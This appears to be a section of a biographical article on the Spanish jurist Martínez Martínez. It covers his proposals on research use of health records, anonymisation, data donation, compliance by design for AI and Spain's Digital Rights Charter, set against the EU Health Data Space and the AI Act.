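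## Positions and public advice on health data, AI and digital rights

Martínez believes that Spanish hospitals can open far more of their records to researchers without breaking data protection law. In 2015 he co-wrote a two-page manifesto on security and privacy in healthcare, which the Universitat de València lists among his publications. In a 2017 article, he asked whether the debate between health research and privacy was a false one. He submitted his most detailed plan to Congress on 3 June 2020, when a committee on recovery from the Covid-19 crisis was taking suggestions from the public.

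### A closed store for health records

Martínez Martínez (2020) begins *Entornos de open data y Donantes de datos para la investigación* with the obstacles under the older law. A hospital could release anonymous records, or identifiable ones with the patient's consent, but this consent usually covered one specific study, and researchers could rarely reuse the data for another. Lawyers generally advised the regional health services against giving even anonymised records to outsiders. In practice, access went mostly to the public system's own researchers and to publicly funded projects.

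The LOPDGDD removed several of these obstacles. A patient can now consent to research in a whole medical field, such as cancer. Researchers can also reuse data from one study for research in a related area if they publish the details, notify the patients and obtain a favourable report from an ethics committee. Martínez concludes that the legal basis is adequate and that hospitals mainly lack organisation. In his view, they need to settle who may decide on the use of data, and they need standard contracts and procedures.

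Others were less satisfied with the 2018 law. In *Valoración nueva LOPD*, the Spanish public health society SESPAS called the rules clearly insufficient because health statutes and data protection law referred readers to each other. datos.gob.es' *La reutilización de los datos sanitarios* describes the law as an important first step, but one that is limited in scope and overlooks how scattered the health rules are. Martínez is right that a legal basis exists, but the rules a hospital manager would have to find take up about sixteen of the 38 pages in his own proposal.

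His solution is a "controlled data lake", a large store of records that researchers can analyse but not copy. A researcher defines the analysis, software runs it where the data are, and the researcher receives only the result. Beforehand, the operator has to set the permitted purposes, confirm that the hospital obtained the data lawfully, and have each team agree by contract not to re-identify anyone. The system also records how people use it.

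Martínez adds that public hospitals' records might count as public property, while patients would keep their own rights over them. Outsiders, including companies, would then have to get access on equal and transparent terms. Critics of commercial use would challenge him on this point. De Lecuona and Villalobos-Quesada, in *El valor y el precio de los datos personales de salud*, cite two Catalan projects, VISC+ and PADRIS, as lessons against monetising health data on a massive scale. *Review of the methodological, ethical, legal and social issues of research projects* warns of "opportunistic interests disguised as research" and wants ethics committees to acquire new skills. Neither work responds to Martínez. His plan calls for a list of prohibited uses, but his conditions for the data lake don't specify which uses it should include.

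### When is a record anonymous?

The plan depends on a dispute about anonymity. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on anonymisation. As Martínez reads it, data are not anonymous if any third party in the world could technically identify the people in them. He objects that this ignores where the data are. He thinks it is irrelevant that a brilliant statistician at MIT could identify the patients if that statistician cannot access the records. He concedes that the opinion treats access restrictions as relevant context.

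Four years later, Martínez Martínez (2024) was blunter, calling the authorities' idea of anonymisation "not sustainable" in *Building governance for health data spaces and infrastructures*, a talk at an Eclipse Foundation event. He argued that robust anonymisation is adequate inside a secure environment that records every use and applies further techniques. These include differential privacy, which adds calculated noise to results; multi-party computation, which lets several hospitals produce a joint result without showing each other their data; and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

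The extra techniques matter because even aggregate answers can reveal one person's diagnosis. Suppose that only one woman in a village was born in 1984. A researcher asks the data lake how many women there have a certain disease, and the answer is three. The researcher then excludes women born in 1984, and the answer is two. Anyone who knows the village and sees both answers can tell that she has the disease, although nobody has opened her record. Isolating the raw data does not prevent this, and a log reveals it only afterwards. Adding noise or refusing to report small numbers can prevent it, so the safeguards Martínez named in 2024 are better than the isolation and contractual promises at the centre of his 2020 plan.

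In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice gave his criticism some support. It held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But a hospital that keeps the key to the code still holds personal data and has duties to its patients under the GDPR.

Martínez has also accused data protection authorities of holding back innovation in Spain. This criticism is only partly fair to the AEPD on health research. By his own account, the agency accepted in a 2018 report that patients could consent to broad fields of research. In *Protección de datos personales en el ámbito de la salud* (2023), Jesús Rubí Navarrete of the AEPD presented the GDPR and the LOPDGDD as giving flexibility to promote such research.

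### Data donors and tired patients

In 2003 Martínez doubted that consent protected internet users, but in the 2020 proposal he called it a very safe bet for health research. He argued that consent frees hospitals from relying on disputed anonymisation, gives patients real control, and lets doctors contact a patient when a study reveals a better treatment. He also rejected the objection that asking takes too much effort, since a health service that sends appointment reminders to mobile phones can send consent requests the same way.

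He therefore proposed a national plan for "data donors", starting with a pilot at hospitals in several regions. Staff would tell patients about the project during a consultation and ask permission to send them a link, for example by WhatsApp. At home, the patient would watch a video, complete a step-by-step form and confirm their identity with a PIN. Alternatively, trained volunteers would approach patients as they left.

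Martínez wanted a clear separation between medical care and data collection, so that patients could choose freely. Raising the subject in the consulting room weakens that separation, because some patients will not want to disappoint their doctor. Letting them decide at home reduces this pressure, and the volunteer version could reduce it further if the doctor didn't mention the project at all.

Saluscoop (2020), a citizens' cooperative for health data, submitted a different model to the same committee. Its members manage their own data and donate them on terms they choose, under a licence. The cooperative developed this licence with the public by assessing more than 8,000 donation scenarios. In Martínez's plan, institutions design the terms and patients accept or refuse them. This is easier for a hospital to run, but a patient who agrees to cancer research in general cannot exclude a particular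 company.

By 2024 he had lost some confidence in donation. He told his audience that asking for consent to each specific use was "technologically feasible, but emotionally impossible". He expected everyone except patients closely involved in research to tire of clicking, which would make voluntary donation extremely difficult. The 2020 plan could still work with one broad consent, but his doubts make a national scheme of donors look much less promising. *Nuevos desafíos en torno al big data* (2019) questions the central role of prior consent for other reasons, including fragmented regulation and the risk of cyberattacks and massive leaks, which consent does not prevent.

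### HealthData 29 and the European rules

HealthData 29 put some of these ideas into practice as a legal guide and a repository for sharing health data. Martínez Martínez developed it with Fundación 29 de Febrero, the law firm Garrigues and the Spanish subsidiary of Microsoft, the company that sponsors his chair. On 7 April 2021 it shared an AEPD award for good practice in data protection with Consent Commons, a set of icons that explain how an organisation uses data. Martínez Martínez was a former employee of the AEPD and one of its critics. The award shows that the AEPD approved of the approach, but not how well the repository protects patients once many researchers use it.

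People with rare diseases often have the most to gain from sharing their data in such a repository, because no single hospital sees enough patients to learn much. But they are also the easiest to identify, since a diagnosis, an age and a region may fit only one person.

*El escudo permeable* (2026) suggests a more general objection to legal guides. It discusses the Royal Free case, in which a London hospital trust gave Google DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients and the British regulator later found that the trust had broken data protection law. The paper concludes that the main danger is an appearance of legal sufficiency replacing real protection for patients. It does not address Martínez, but its conclusion applies to any project that relies on model contracts. A footnote in his 2020 proposal partly addresses this concern. By compliance he means respecting the principles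 and values of the whole legal system, which is more than having the right data protection paperwork.

The EU has since adopted the European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of 11 February 2025. For secondary use, a researcher or company must obtain a permit from a public body, work with the data in a secure environment, and take out only results that identify nobody. The regulation bans some uses, such as advertising and setting insurance premiums, which fills in part of the list that Martínez had left open. Patients can opt out, though member states may override this for certain public purposes.

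The secure environment closely resembles his controlled data lake, although nothing suggests he was its source. Consent is handled quite differently than in his donor plan, because patients who do nothing are included. This avoids click fatigue, but many people will contribute without having decided to. According to datos.gob.es, the requirements take effect gradually between 2025 and 2031, and most of those on secondary use do not apply until March 2029.

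In the 2024 talk, Martínez also pointed out practical problems with the draft regulation. If an analysis runs across hospitals in several countries and one hospital's system fails, the remaining data may be less varied and the resulting AI biased. Hospitals also need to track versions of each dataset, because patients may withdraw after researchers have begun using it.

### Compliance by design for AI

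Martínez takes a similar approach to AI, which is to apply existing law and build it into the system early. In *Designing artificial intelligence. Challenges and strategies for achieving regulatory compliance*, Martínez Martínez (2019) objects to the idea that innovators must "break things". He argues that successful technology companies have treated fines and compensation as a business cost, and that legislators respond by regulating one technology after another, always too slowly. But constitutional rights and ordinary statutes already apply to new products, so developers cannot excuse themselves by calling the law analogue.

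He also came to read Article 18.4 of the Constitution more broadly. He complains that courts and scholars used it to establish a right to data protection and neglected its other possibilities, and cites his own 2004 book on the point. He now reads the article as requiring the legislature to organise the proper use of computing, which can mean promoting it as well as limiting it, and to consider every fundamental right, not just the right to private life that was central to his early work.

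Data protection law supplies the method. Its design duty concerns personal data, whereas Martínez wants teams to check a planned AI system against all the law that applies to it, including the rules on discrimination, employment and fair trials. He borrows seven stages of software development from the Norwegian data protection authority. His own illustration is photo tagging on social networks, which at first let users tag anyone without restriction. Suppose a network now wants software that recognises faces and suggests the tags:

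1. **Training.** The developers learn that Spanish law protects a person's image, so they know when to ask for legal help.
2. **Requirements.** A lawyer identifies the relevant rules, including Article 18.1 of the Constitution, a 1982 statute on honour, privacy and image, and the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data. The team then assesses the risks.
3. **Design.** The software compares only the faces of users who have opted in, and a tag stays hidden until the person accepts it. The team records its reasons.
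4. **Coding.** A programmer notices that the software could also group strangers by face. The lawyer examines this before anyone uses it.
5. **Testing.** The team checks that the software ignores people who have not opted in and that it doesn't make more mistakes with some groups than with others.
6. **Release.** The team confirms that the finished product has the protective settings switched on.
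7. **Maintenance.** Complaints and errors lead to changes, and the cycle starts again.

For the risk assessment, Martínez reproduces an AEPD table that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. If unwanted tags are very likely (4) and serious (3), the risk is 12 out of 16. An opt-in might reduce the likelihood to 1 and the risk to 3. A weakness of this method is that a catastrophic but unlikely harm scores 4, the same as a trivial harm that is almost certain. Martínez partly allows for this by accepting some risk in general, but not where the harm to people's rights would be intolerable. For serious risks, he points to the GDPR's fuller impact assessment, which may show that a product is unfeasible.

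The harder problem is turning legal language into instructions for software. The Dutch scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes raised this objection to data protection by design in their 2014 paper *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded*. In photo tagging, for example, a rule of "no tag without consent" is easy to program but stricter than the 1982 statute, which lets people publish pictures of a public figure at a public event without consent. To apply that exception, the software would have to determine who is a public figure and what counts as a public event.

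Martínez recommends keeping lawyers on the team throughout the life of the system, so that nobody has to translate the law once and for all. This works well for tagging, where the network can choose the stricter rule with little downside. It works less well for the American parole software that he lists among his examples of bias. A team can aim for equal false alarm rates across racial groups, or make a given score mean the same risk in each group, but it generally cannot do both when recorded reoffending differs between the groups. The law forbids discrimination but doesn't specify which measure to use, so a lawyer can point out the choice but can't find the answer in a statute. A small company may also be unable to afford a lawyer.

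### What the AI Act made binding

The EU AI Act of 2024 made several of these recommendations legal duties, mainly for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after its release. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain systems. In a footnote, Martínez imagines an insurer that combines climate, pollution and lifestyle data by postcode to price each customer's risk. If the insurer used AI to do this for life or health insurance, the system would be high-risk under the Act and the insurer would have to carry out such an assessment.

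European expert groups and regulators were working on similar ideas, so he was not the source of these rules. He wanted a permanent legal adviser on every project, which the Act does not require, and he meant his method for all AI, whereas the Act places few duties on most low-risk systems. The Act also regulates one particular technology, a type of legislation he had criticised as slow, though he accepted that new laws would be needed in time.

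The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. So has a duty on organisations to ensure that their staff understand AI, which resembles his training stage. Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In late 2026, developers therefore cannot rely on the original dates.

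### Advice to parliaments and governments

Martínez has also advised lawmakers directly. On 2 April 2014 he appeared before a subcommittee of Congress that was studying social networks, including the protection of vulnerable people and online transactions. On 15 March 2018 he spoke to the Justice Committee, as a former president of APEP, about the bill that became the LOPDGDD. The following month he appeared before the Valencian parliament on a bill about preventing malpractice in the regional administration. These hearings are listed in his CV.

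He later praised the LOPDGDD's list of digital rights as a practical way to add guarantees without reforming the Constitution. Another provision of the law let political parties collect data on people's political opinions if they offered "adequate guarantees". The Constitutional Court struck it down in May 2019 because the legislature had not specified those guarantees. Under the judgment, compliance by design is not enough for such an intrusive use of data, and Parliament has to write the main safeguards into the statute.

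The same question arose during the pandemic. Martínez joined the Valencian government's group of scientific experts on Covid-19 in April 2020 and took part in the Spanish rectors' working groups on the crisis. In his proposal to Congress that June, he discussed using people's location data to study the spread of disease. The AEPD and its European counterparts had not accepted this without a sufficiently specific law, and preferred anonymous data. They had good reason to wait for a law, because location data can show where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor. Martínez thought they had dismissed other solutions, but he too saw a gap in the legislation and asked Congress to examine whether it needed to act.

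### The Digital Rights Charter

He began working on digital rights for the Spanish government in 2017, in an expert group at the ministry then responsible for the digital agenda. He later joined the group that the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI convened to prepare the Digital Rights Charter. His university names him as one of the five rapporteurs, while his CV lists him only as a member of the expert groups.

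The government presented the Charter in July 2021. It covers equality, work, health and children's safety online, among other subjects, and has sections on AI and on technologies that read or affect the brain. It calls for AI systems that people can understand and audit, and for a right to challenge automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

The Charter creates no enforceable rights. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, the applicant cannot sue the bank for breaching the Charter, nor can the AEPD fine it for doing so. The applicant has to rely on binding law, such as the GDPR's rules on decisions made solely by automated means. However, a ministry can use the Charter when writing requirements for software it plans to buy, and Parliament can turn one of its principles into a statute. The Charter fits Martínez's belief that the state should guide technology as well as restrict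 it.
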